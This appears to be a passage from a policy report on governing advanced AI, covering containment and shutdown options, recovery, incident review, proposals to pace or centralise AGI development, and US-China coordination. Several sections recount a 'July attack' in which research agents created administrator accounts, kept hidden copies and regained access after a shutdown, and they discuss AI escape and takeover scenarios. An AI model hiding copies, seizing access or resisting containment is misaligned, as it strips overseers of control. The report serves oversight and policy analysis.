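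Gruetzemacher tries to match such measures to the type of incident. If loss of control is accidental, for example because automated systems react to one another too fast for people to intervene, he recommends "circuit-breakers" that act automatically and are easy to reset. If an AI system is deliberately resisting control, he recommends planned escalation, with senior officials approving each step. The mildest measures include isolating particular machines, and more severe ones include shutting down networks and denying the system compute. At the most severe level, governments would shut down power and other critical infrastructure, accepting catastrophic harm to prevent something worse.

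Circuit breakers are a good idea when a false alarm would do little harm. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent, which happened four times in March 2020, and traders lost little by waiting. A cloud company could automatically freeze a new account if it rented hundreds of chips and the owner did not answer the phone. An automatic shutoff for a whole data center would be much more dangerous, because an attacker could try to trigger it.

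The distinction between accidental and deliberate loss of control is harder to use on the first day, when nobody knows which has happened. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework. In the cloud case, isolating the rented chips makes sense under either explanation, so officials could do that first and postpone the harder choice until they know whether the model resisted.

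Somani and colleagues at RAND consider firewalls and similar defenses essential but possibly insufficient. They warn that containment may not work at all if an AI system has gained significant control over resources before anyone detects it. In 2025, Michael Vermeer, also of RAND, examined three of the most extreme options for that situation: using specialised AI to fight the escaped system, shutting down the global internet, and setting off nuclear explosions high above the Earth to create electromagnetic pulses.

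Any of the three would be hard to order. A defensive AI powerful enough to hunt another AI through private networks would create its own risk of loss of control. A global internet shutdown would need the cooperation of many governments, probably after their usual communications had failed. The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above a modern country could disable its hospitals and power grid, but it would not affect copies of the AI on other continents. A foreign government might also mistake the explosion for the start of a nuclear war. In 1962 an American nuclear test 250 miles above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 900 miles away, and damaged several satellites. Even cutting the electricity supply would be a poor way to stop an AI, because large data centers have backup generators and most homes do not.

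The July attack is better evidence for acting early. On July 20, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 software repositories the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By July 23 the company reported that it had shut down everything running on that family of research models, but it found another copy on July 29. OpenAI needed nine days to find every copy on systems it controlled, so a government searching the world's cloud companies would surely need much longer.

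### Recovery

Officials have to decide when it is safe to reconnect the machines. Gruetzemacher argues that they must first eliminate the threat, because lifting containment too early brings the original problem back. OpenAI made roughly this mistake when it resumed testing on July 7, two days after shutting down the service its agents had taken over. On July 19, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

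In the cloud case, the AI company would have to replace every password the model might have seen, and the owners of the servers it contacted would have to check what it had sent them. Homeland Security would lead the effort to help victims. Rebuilding a machine from a clean copy is slower than deleting suspicious files, but it is safer when nobody knows everything the intruder did. OpenAI chose to rebuild its compromised cluster, then allowed work to resume case by case, with new restrictions.

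Restoring services can take far longer than fixing the fault that disrupted them. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, but technicians had to restart many machines by hand, and Delta Air Lines cancelled flights for days. An order to disconnect a data center could cause similarly prolonged disruption, so whoever signs it should know who will restore each essential service and in what order.

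Gruetzemacher argues that preparing for recovery will also make leaders more willing to order a shutdown, because they will know that supplies of food, medicine and power will last. This is probably true, but a government that believes a shutdown is painless may order one too soon. He also suggests that good preparation could deter an AI system from attempting a takeover, but that depends on how such a system would reason, and there is little evidence about that.

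Most incidents will be much smaller than a model escaping. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI accidents to become common, because companies are adding unpredictable agents to systems that are already too complex for anyone to foresee every failure. He cites a survey in which only one in five companies said it had mature controls over its agents. On this view, a country gains an advantage by recovering cheaply from many accidents, and backups and manual controls are worth paying for even if no model ever escapes.

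### Review

After a plane crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence from the airline and the manufacturer, and usually publishes its first factual findings within about a month. No American body has that role for AI. The nearest equivalent was the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and outside experts that studied major cyberattacks. It could not compel companies to give evidence. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks.

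The July attack had an independent review only because OpenAI agreed to one. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They refused payment but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand full transcripts, and extra data on request. It also decided which questions and dates they could cover, and could remove any non-public information from their report. The researchers say their report notes every removal that mattered to their conclusions. The review did not cover OpenAI's own response or its repair plans, so the reviewers did not check why staff let the test continue on June 27.

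The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find what in training caused such behaviour and judge whether a company's remedies would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests shorter initial investigations to establish basic facts sooner. In the cloud case, the first report could cover how many copies existed and which systems they had reached, because other companies would need that information immediately.

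A review changes little if companies are free to ignore it. Ortega's proposed agency could examine the model involved, find the cause and require every relevant AI company to strengthen its security, including those that had no incident. He takes this partly from aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration can use the lessons of one crash to make rules for all airlines. With this power, the agency could have required other companies to check their test environments in August, instead of leaving each to decide what to learn from OpenAI's report. The power would also give officials great influence over the design of a technology that few in government understand well. Congress could reduce the risk of bad requirements by making the agency publish its reasons, keeping only exploitable details secret, and by letting companies propose a different fix that meets the same standard.

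## Should a government speed up, slow down or take over development?

Even if a government can contain a runaway AI agent, it still has to decide how soon it wants more capable ones and who should build them. A president could help companies reach AGI faster, slow them down while safety work catches up, or take over development. A government could also combine these approaches, for example by approving new power stations for AI companies while limiting what those companies train.

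### Speeding up

In a 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google head Eric Schmidt, gives a fuller plan in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the president.

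The think tank wants the government to fund several "moonshot" programmes at once. One would be a large computing cluster on a military base near Washington, where permits come quickly and the armed forces have their own engineers. A general would lead it, on the model of Operation Warp Speed. A committee of well-known scientists would steer the programmes for the first six months and report directly to the president. A national infrastructure bank would offer cheap loans, guarantee other lenders' loans and buy shares in AGI projects.

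Government help matters most for electricity. American companies can pay for power stations, but they need government approval to build transmission lines. China generated about 8,950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2022, roughly twice the American total. Money is a smaller problem, since private investors put almost nine times as much into AI in the United States as in China in 2023.

The case for subsidising the research itself is weaker. The Special Competitive Studies Project thinks the country can support several moonshots because AGI is not "a pure hardware game". But it also asks for a new computing cluster and a bank to finance infrastructure, which suggests hardware matters a great deal. Several large projects would compete with each other, and with the companies that already lead the field, for the same chips and electricity.

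Supporters of a race believe that the first country to reach AGI will set the terms for everyone else. Marsh objects in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that it is unclear how such a race would end. The United States could use its lead to impose its will on China, or hand control to AI systems that might not share human goals. China could anticipate either outcome and escalate, perhaps to war. The two governments might also make a deal late in the race, but by then they would have many more chips to track and would trust each other less.

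One reply is that a stronger American position gives China more reason to negotiate. Marsh accepts this but points out that a stronger position also makes racing more attractive to the United States. The Special Competitive Studies Project wants the National Security Council to prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that other countries use as weapons. Chinese officials who learned of such plans would probably prepare their own.

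Speed is also worth less if a rival can steal the result. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, warns that China could obtain superhuman AI right after a poorly guarded American company built it. The Special Competitive Studies Project would require AGI developers to have strong cybersecurity, which would help but also slow them down. Permits and power lines are the safest part of the Special Competitive Studies Project's plan, because the country can use the electricity whatever happens to AI.

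### Slowing down

In June 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for compulsory testing of advanced models for several dangers, including automated AI research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). By September he wanted the whole industry to slow down. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI now does a growing share of the work of building its successors, known as recursive self-improvement, and he fears that this could outpace people's ability to control the results. The second is the July attack on Hugging Face, which makes him worry that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better behaved swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

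Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack, so researchers could learn from them how to prevent such behaviour. He believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. He does not propose to halt training. He wants outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then common limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments.

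More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back international work on the tools and rules that countries would need to control the speed of automated AI development. A person could therefore sign it without wanting companies to slow down yet. Dean Ball, one of the signatories, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate" (quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*), which makes sense only if progress is about to accelerate sharply.

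The AI Futures Project has sketched four ways for the government to impose a slowdown. The simplest is a temporary pause during which companies must use all their compute to serve customers with existing models. They would keep their income but could not train new models.

A milder rule would limit how much of its compute a company could use to make its models more capable. A company with 100,000 chips, for example, would have to use at least 70,000 to serve outside customers and 25,000 for safety research, leaving at most 5,000 for improving capabilities. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from other research, so they would check that the company published the results and most of the code. A company that used its safety research chips to make its models more capable would then be paying for work that it had to share with every competitor. Chinese competitors could read it too,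 which is one reason to let companies withhold some details.

A third rule would let companies use AI in their own research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would target recursive self-improvement directly, and the public would often get a model before its developer could use it to build the next one. Sceptics might accept the rule, because if AI contributes little to AI research, waiting would barely slow that research. Amodei has proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's own experimental wait is 14 days, about a twentieth of the nine months the AI Futures Project suggests.

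The group's preferred rule would limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the government would set a monthly maximum. As an illustration, the group supposes a 75 per cent chance that AI irreversibly takes over if companies go at full speed, and about 40 per cent if regulation slows them as much as competition with China allows. With three companies and an 18-month transition, keeping the risk near 40 per cent means a limit of roughly 1 per cent per company per month, because 54 company-months at that rate give a 42 per cent chance of at least one disaster. The group concedes that this limit is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours.

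These figures are guesses, and a government could abuse a rule that depends on them. Officials who disliked a company could press assessors to rate it dangerous, and the company would find it hard to prove bias. A rule about compute treats all companies alike, and a company can use its records to show that it complied. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 is a good reason to begin with rules that leave officials less discretion, even if those rules match the danger less closely.

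Another approach is to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, call for in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers could compare models by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. They can calculate it during training with little extra computation, but a general score may not reveal a sudden improvement in one dangerous skill, so OpenAI would combine it with other tests.

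Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". His refusal matters even for voluntary limits, because competitors would need the government's help to make some agreements lawful.

One objection to slowing down is that China would catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to close it if the United States stopped. This is because Chinese companies rely partly on distillation and American research, and would soon run out of new material. If China came close, the United States could speed up again. The estimate is untested and comes from people who want a slowdown. Amodei wants to protect the lead with tighter controls on chips and better defenses against theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic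 co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Another objection is that companies calling for caution may have a commercial interest in it. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while it called for caution. A limit on progress could also protect the companies already in front. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading when Amodei published a second essay in November, soon after the company's stock market debut. One morning's trading proves little, and a company that profits from a remedy can still be right about the danger. But officials should get independent advice on any rule that the leading companies help to write.

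Other critics think a slowdown is too weak. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Such a ban would need a legal test for when AI becomes too powerful to control, and none exists. An interim limit on training would be easier to enforce, and Congress could tighten it as tests improved.

### What the company pauses covered

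Companies slowed or stopped some of their work three times in the second half of 2026, and these cases show how much the word "pause" can leave open:

| Company and start | What it stopped | How long | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Internal work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements | Less than four weeks before Astra's rollout began | OpenAI; officials knew its plans but had no right to its records |
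| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | No end date in its November essay | OpenAI, which had just promised to admit outside evaluators |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, into January | Anthropic, and its outside evaluators if they had enough access |

Anthropic delayed pretraining a new model mainly to protect its model weights better and to improve the new model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic could still sell its existing models and use them for research in the meantime, so the delay was much narrower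 than the pause the AI Futures Project describes.

Elon Musk doubted that research would slow but thought companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would protect people from misuse of a new model, but it would also leave the most capable models inside the companies, where officials can see least. It would not stop a company from using those models to build successors.

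Outsiders could do little to confirm these pauses. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, but the blogger thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the same access as employees, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. To confirm a training pause, an evaluator would need records of all the company's compute, since the company could halt one project and move its chips to another.

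A company that pauses alone also loses ground to its competitors. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, would have companies pause together. In one version, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all of the developers pause if any model fails. A company would then lose less ground by being honest about a bad result. However, a careless company could repeatedly hold up careful ones, so the auditor would need a way to let the others resume. In the most demanding version, the law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

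In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and broader measures to pace progress. Officials could block models they judged unsafe. He would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, whereas OpenAI's June blueprint would have replaced state laws on the same risks. He still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. Thezvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause that bound everyone, since the concern about authoritarian states would then no longer apply.

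### Taking over

Government control comes in degrees. In the mildest form, officials buy what they want through contracts and leave the company in charge. The government can also take a share of a company. In 2025 the U.S. government obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets the president veto certain decisions and appoint a director. A government director at an AI company would learn the company's plans early, but the other directors could outvote them.

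Hastings-Woodhouse describes a stronger method that stops short of nationalisation. The president could use the Defense Production Act to claim so much compute for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. She notes that lawyers dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The most interventionist option is for the government to run a single AGI project itself.

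The best reason for a government to take over development is that a single project could choose to stop. A company that pauses alone may lose to a competitor, so companies find it hard to use a lead for safety work. Marsh describes a plan in which the government builds a lead of at least a year over China and then uses that time for alignment research. He expects this to go better than a race between companies, but much worse than an agreement with China. A government can also protect one site from spies better than it could protect five companies.

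Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise development. She interviewed specialists about how to make such a project less dangerous and proposed seven safety features:

| Feature | How it would work | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Engineers report at set intervals, after each large increase in compute and whenever a listed danger appears | Tests miss an ability |
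| Pause protocols | Staff or leaders can stop work, and each new stage requires evidence of safety | Everyone waits for someone else to stop it |
| Board oversight | Technical experts approve or reject new training runs | The president replaces members who say no |
| Audit and risk monitoring | A separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint | The team has too little evidence |
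| Geopolitics division | Specialists track rivals and plan for theft, attack or a power grab inside the project | Exaggerated reports encourage haste |
| Verification project | Engineers develop ways to check a future international agreement | The tools arrive too late |
| Automated research plan | The board limits what AI may do in the project's own research | AI works faster than the board can follow |

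For urgent reports, she would copy CRITIC, a system that American agencies created in 1959 to send warnings to the president. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She also wants engineers to be able to challenge a decision through a representative, so that managers don't learn who objected.

A government would probably create a national AGI project to beat China, and people who have promised to win a race will find it hard to recommend stopping. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants leaders to keep the option of abandoning rapid development. This is sensible, but they would have to agree at the start what evidence would make them stop, because by the time it arrived, thousands of careers and billions of dollars would depend on continuing.

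### Could a centralised project escape democratic control?

Rulers have always needed other people's help. A president who wanted to ignore an election would need soldiers, police officers, prosecutors and clerks to obey him, and enough refusals would stop him. AI that could do most of these people's work would weaken this protection. Marsh warns that AGI could break many institutions because they depend on human thought being slow and expensive.

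A centralised project would make the danger worse by putting the most capable AI under one chain of command. People outside the project would have no comparable system to check or resist it with. Its leaders could cite the Chinese threat as a reason why only they may use the models, and claim that openness would slow the country down. Marsh thinks such claims would help them amass power. Secrecy would keep Congress and the courts from learning what was happening, as it kept most of Congress from learning about the Manhattan Project.

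A small group of engineers could train the models to obey one person, and outsiders would have no chance to test for it. That person could be the president, but a project director or an executive at the main contractor might control the system more directly than any elected official. Control could also become this concentrated without anyone planning it from the start, if officials imposed sensible limits on access during an emergency and then kept them for years, as presidents have kept emergency powers.

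One response is to divide authority. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's design, Congress would give a board legal power to approve or reject new training runs and wider permissions for a model. That would stop a project director from acting alone. It would be a weaker check on a president who could dismiss the board, and in recent years the Supreme Court has let presidents remove the heads of many independent bodies. Congress could reduce this problem by appointing some members of an advisory panel with full access, though the panel could only issue warnings.

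Outside oversight would help too. Marsh proposes a joint select committee on AGI, with members from both houses of Congress, its own expert staff and the power to demand testimony and confidential information. He values Congress for its range of views and because its membership changes less abruptly than an administration's. His committee would spend two years investigating AI companies, but a permanent one could oversee a government project. The committee's members would have to know what to ask for, so the project's engineers would need a protected way to contact them.

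Congress, the courts and the government's internal watchdogs could also have access to the same AI as the project's leaders, so that no single office has a monopoly on the best analysis. But every additional copy of the weights gives spies another target, so these institutions would probably have to use the models through a secure connection that the project controlled. Keeping two or more separate projects would give stronger protection, because it would be harder for one group to control all advanced AI. The Special Competitive Studies Project wants parallel moonshots for a different reason, to improve the odds of success.

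Leaving AGI to companies could concentrate power in the hands of a few executives. Alberto thinks two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. Voters can't remove these companies' executives, and a company that had automated its research could keep its best model to itself. Marsh thinks the United States is fairly resistant to coups and that much of the danger comes from company leaders acting in secret. Altman and Brockman argue that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, but two or three companies provide only limited competition.

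A company has no army or police force, so a government that knows what the company is doing can still stop it. A centralised government project would combine the most capable AI with the powers of the state. Several companies with strict reporting duties therefore seem safer than one government project. That judgment could change if one company were about to pull far ahead of the others, or if its security were so poor that a foreign state would soon obtain its best model.

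### The facts in dispute

People who agree about democracy and safety can still choose different courses because they disagree about three facts, one of which is the size of the first-mover advantage. If the first country to build AGI would stay ahead for decades, a government has strong reasons to speed up or take over development. If others would catch up within months, a government gains little by racing. Experience so far suggests that leads will be short, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but AI that improves itself might make a small lead grow. The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for four years without gaining lasting control over its rivals. A large first-mover advantage would also strengthen the objection to a centralised project, because whoever controlled the project would gain the same advantage over everyone else in the country.

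The difficulty of alignment matters just as much. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic's view that building safe advanced AI could lie "anywhere on the spectrum from very easy to impossible". A race is much less dangerous if alignment is easy, but if it is very hard, the winner would lose control of its system and reaching AGI first would be worthless. She suggests watching whether methods that reduce deception and cheating keep working as models grow. The Hugging Face attack suggests that today's methods are inadequate, although it arose from a badly made test. Thezvi complains that Amodei never explains why he thinks companies can build AI safely, or how Anthropic would find out in time that it could not.

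The US lead over China determines how long a slowdown could last. The AI Futures Project expects a slowdown by the United States alone to gain at most about a year, while thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests. The Special Competitive Studies Project's figures on electricity suggest the lead could shrink, because China could build data centers faster once it had enough chips. A president who planned to speed up again when China came close would need to know early that this was happening, but in RAND's "Cyber Surprise" exercise, players could not tell what a secret Chinese system could do.

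*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker et al., 2026) argues that people will benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful control over their lives and the competing powers remain stable enough to make that possible. A government can pursue the first condition at home whether it speeds up, slows down or takes over development, but it can't meet the second on its own.

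## What could be arranged with other governments?

A US president who wanted help from other governments could start by agreeing on an emergency channel with them. Sharing incident reports and testing models together would require more of each side. Limits on AI development would require far more, especially a halt that inspectors could verify. So far the United States and China have announced an emergency channel and a dialogue.

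### The channel with China

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which cites China's commerce ministry. Later that month, Chinese president Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two governments announced a communication channel for incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

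The U.S. and Chinese announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The White House wrote "super intelligence" and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council wrote "AI" and promised it "in November 2026". The presidents' remarks differed more. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, while Xi called for keeping AI "always under human control".

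It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. Xi raised AI safety with Trump in Shenzhen on November 19. The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that officials had confirmed a separate round of talks for November 27, but no public account of it had appeared by early December.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also run the trade talks, lead the dialogue, according to UDN. Both can speak for their presidents, but neither would normally handle an emergency such as a runaway model at night. The link to trade also makes the dialogue vulnerable to trade disputes. The two countries' trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and China objected in November to the new American rule on renting chips. Officials could run the incident channel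 separately so that it stays open if the trade talks collapse.

Neither the US nor China has published a definition of an incident or said who would answer a call. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as one.

### Two Cold War precedents

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to link their capitals by teletype, a machine that prints text. They preferred text to speech because it left a record and gave translators time. Each side wrote in its own language and maintained the equipment on its own territory. They used commercial encryption machines, so neither side had to reveal its own codes.

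President Johnson used the line in June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* during the Six-Day War. He told Moscow that American planes were flying towards the ship to investigate, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake their purpose. An AI channel would need to carry the same kind of message, explaining an action that looks hostile before the other side responds.

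The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 was meant to prevent such misunderstandings. American and Soviet warships had been following each other at dangerously close range, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The agreement required captains to use agreed signals, stay out of the other side's formations and not simulate attacks by aiming weapons. Naval officers from both countries then met privately every year to discuss incidents.

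Rivals could accept both agreements because neither required them to cut their forces or admit inspectors. The navies could even keep spying on each other. The United States rejected a Soviet proposal for fixed minimum distances between ships, which would have been clearer but would have restricted surveillance.

A similar agreement for AI could require each country's companies to make their agents identify themselves on foreign government networks and leave when told to. It would be harder to apply than the naval rules, because a captain can see whose ship is following him, while the operators of a hacked port may not know whose agent is in their computers or whether a person sent it.

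The main risk of a hotline is that nobody answers. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, US officials spent hours trying to reach someone in Beijing. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Military contacts have improved since then. The two countries' crisis-communications group met in Washington on November 2 and 3, 2026, and their maritime safety group met in Shanghai later that month, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

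In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) want the US and China to communicate routinely before a crisis. Operators of the Washington-Moscow hotline tested it every hour. A US-China channel for AI could carry a daily test message at almost no expense, and officials who received no reply would learn of a problem while there was still time to fix it.

### Sharing incident reports

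If an American company's AI agent broke into the computers of a Chinese port, an American official could tell Beijing which network addresses the agent was using and when the company expected to stop it, without revealing how it got in. Chinese engineers could check part of this account by blocking those addresses and seeing whether the attack ended.

The official can send that message only if the company has reported the breach. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, points out that both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and then agree on which incidents are serious enough to tell each other about. China already requires prompt reports of serious cyber incidents, while the United States demands AI reports without specifying a penalty for failing to provide them.

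The threshold for reporting an incident could depend on the harm caused or on the AI's behaviour. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic damage, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo suggests the lower threshold of unauthorised access to computers in the other country. That threshold would have covered OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal, where nobody was hurt. It would also produce more reports, so officials might send minor ones in a monthly batch and reserve the urgent line for attacks still under way.

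Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reprints a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The commentary raises similar questions: which events governments must report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if one side stays silent. A formal penalty for silence may be impossible, since neither country would submit to one. But if a government hid an attack, the other would be less likely to believe its next reassurance.

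### Joint testing, and what allies could offer or demand

Governments that trust each other can test models together. Since November 2024, a network with ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, has run joint exercises. One compared the same models in ten languages and found that their safeguards were often slightly weaker outside English, a weakness that American testers working alone could easily miss.

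Joint testing of unreleased models with China is unlikely, because each side would fear giving away secrets, but the two governments could still compare methods. Bessent said in November that he expected an exchange of "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Gilad Abiri proposes in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the next round discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Tests for deception would be a reasonable first topic, but detailed tests for biological weapons would not, because a good set of questions can show an attacker what they need to know.

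Allies without leading AI companies can still contribute a lot. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Factories in Taiwan produce most of those chips, South Korean companies supply most of the fast memory they need, and Japan makes essential chemicals. If these governments refused to take part, the United States could not control the supply of chips for long. The European Union has a large market and a law that requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Britain's AI Security Institute can check an American company's claims with its own tests.

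In return, allies could demand prompt warnings, early access to defensive models for their hospitals and banks, and a share in decisions about when a model is too dangerous to release. Australia has the best case for demanding prompt warnings, because OpenAI was slow to tell it about the Medicare breach. Allies will find it harder to get access to defensive models when a US administration wants to limit how many people can use a model with strong hacking skills. Officials could offer to run such a model on an ally's software without handing over the weights.

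### What limits might rivals accept?

The most recent understanding is between Trump and Xi, who agreed in Shenzhen that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had publicly affirmed the narrower principle that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

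The newer understanding covers much more, but "involve" could mean anything from a person choosing each target to a person approving a list of 500 without time to read it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make themselves. Outsiders could hardly verify compliance in either case, because they can't see how a command post uses its software.

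Limits on AI development have even less support. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong rejected the American companies' calls for a slowdown, according to *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said development comes before everything else, but he would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, another speaker, favoured safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in aviation.

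The two countries might therefore agree to ban particular behaviour, such as letting an AI start training its successor without a person's approval, before they agreed on a speed limit. Each government could enforce such a ban on its own companies, but it would have little way of checking the other's, because the approval might be no more than an employee clicking a button.

### How inspectors could verify a limit

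A limit on compute is easier to check than a limit on behaviour, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors would need to know where the chips are, visit them and find out what they are computing.

Counting new chips is fairly simple, since few factories make them and each chip can carry a serial number. Older chips are harder to trace, especially smuggled ones. Electricity use would help identify large sites. An Nvidia H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, enough for a small city. A thousand need only 1.4 megawatts and could sit inside an ordinary factory.

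Inside a known data center, inspectors could compare the chips with the owner's list and check the cables. Chips training a large model must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, whereas chips answering customers can work in small separate groups, so limiting the connections between groups would make secret training slow. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes another method, in which chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. The company supplies a record of its training, and inspectors rerun parts of the training to see whether the results match the snapshots.

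Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a company used 1 per cent of 100,000 declared chips for a forbidden run, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one chip used in that run. Sampling doesn't help with undeclared chips, so inspectors would also need intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

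The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. In November 2025 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a text under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable. People could keep using existing models. The agreement would sort new training runs by the number of computing operations they used:

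| Operations in the training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed | Up to about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited | More than two years |

The times assume that the chips run at half their maximum speed for low-precision arithmetic. They help explain why the draft also forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An owner who obeyed that rule could train small models in private but would need two years to reach the prohibited level.

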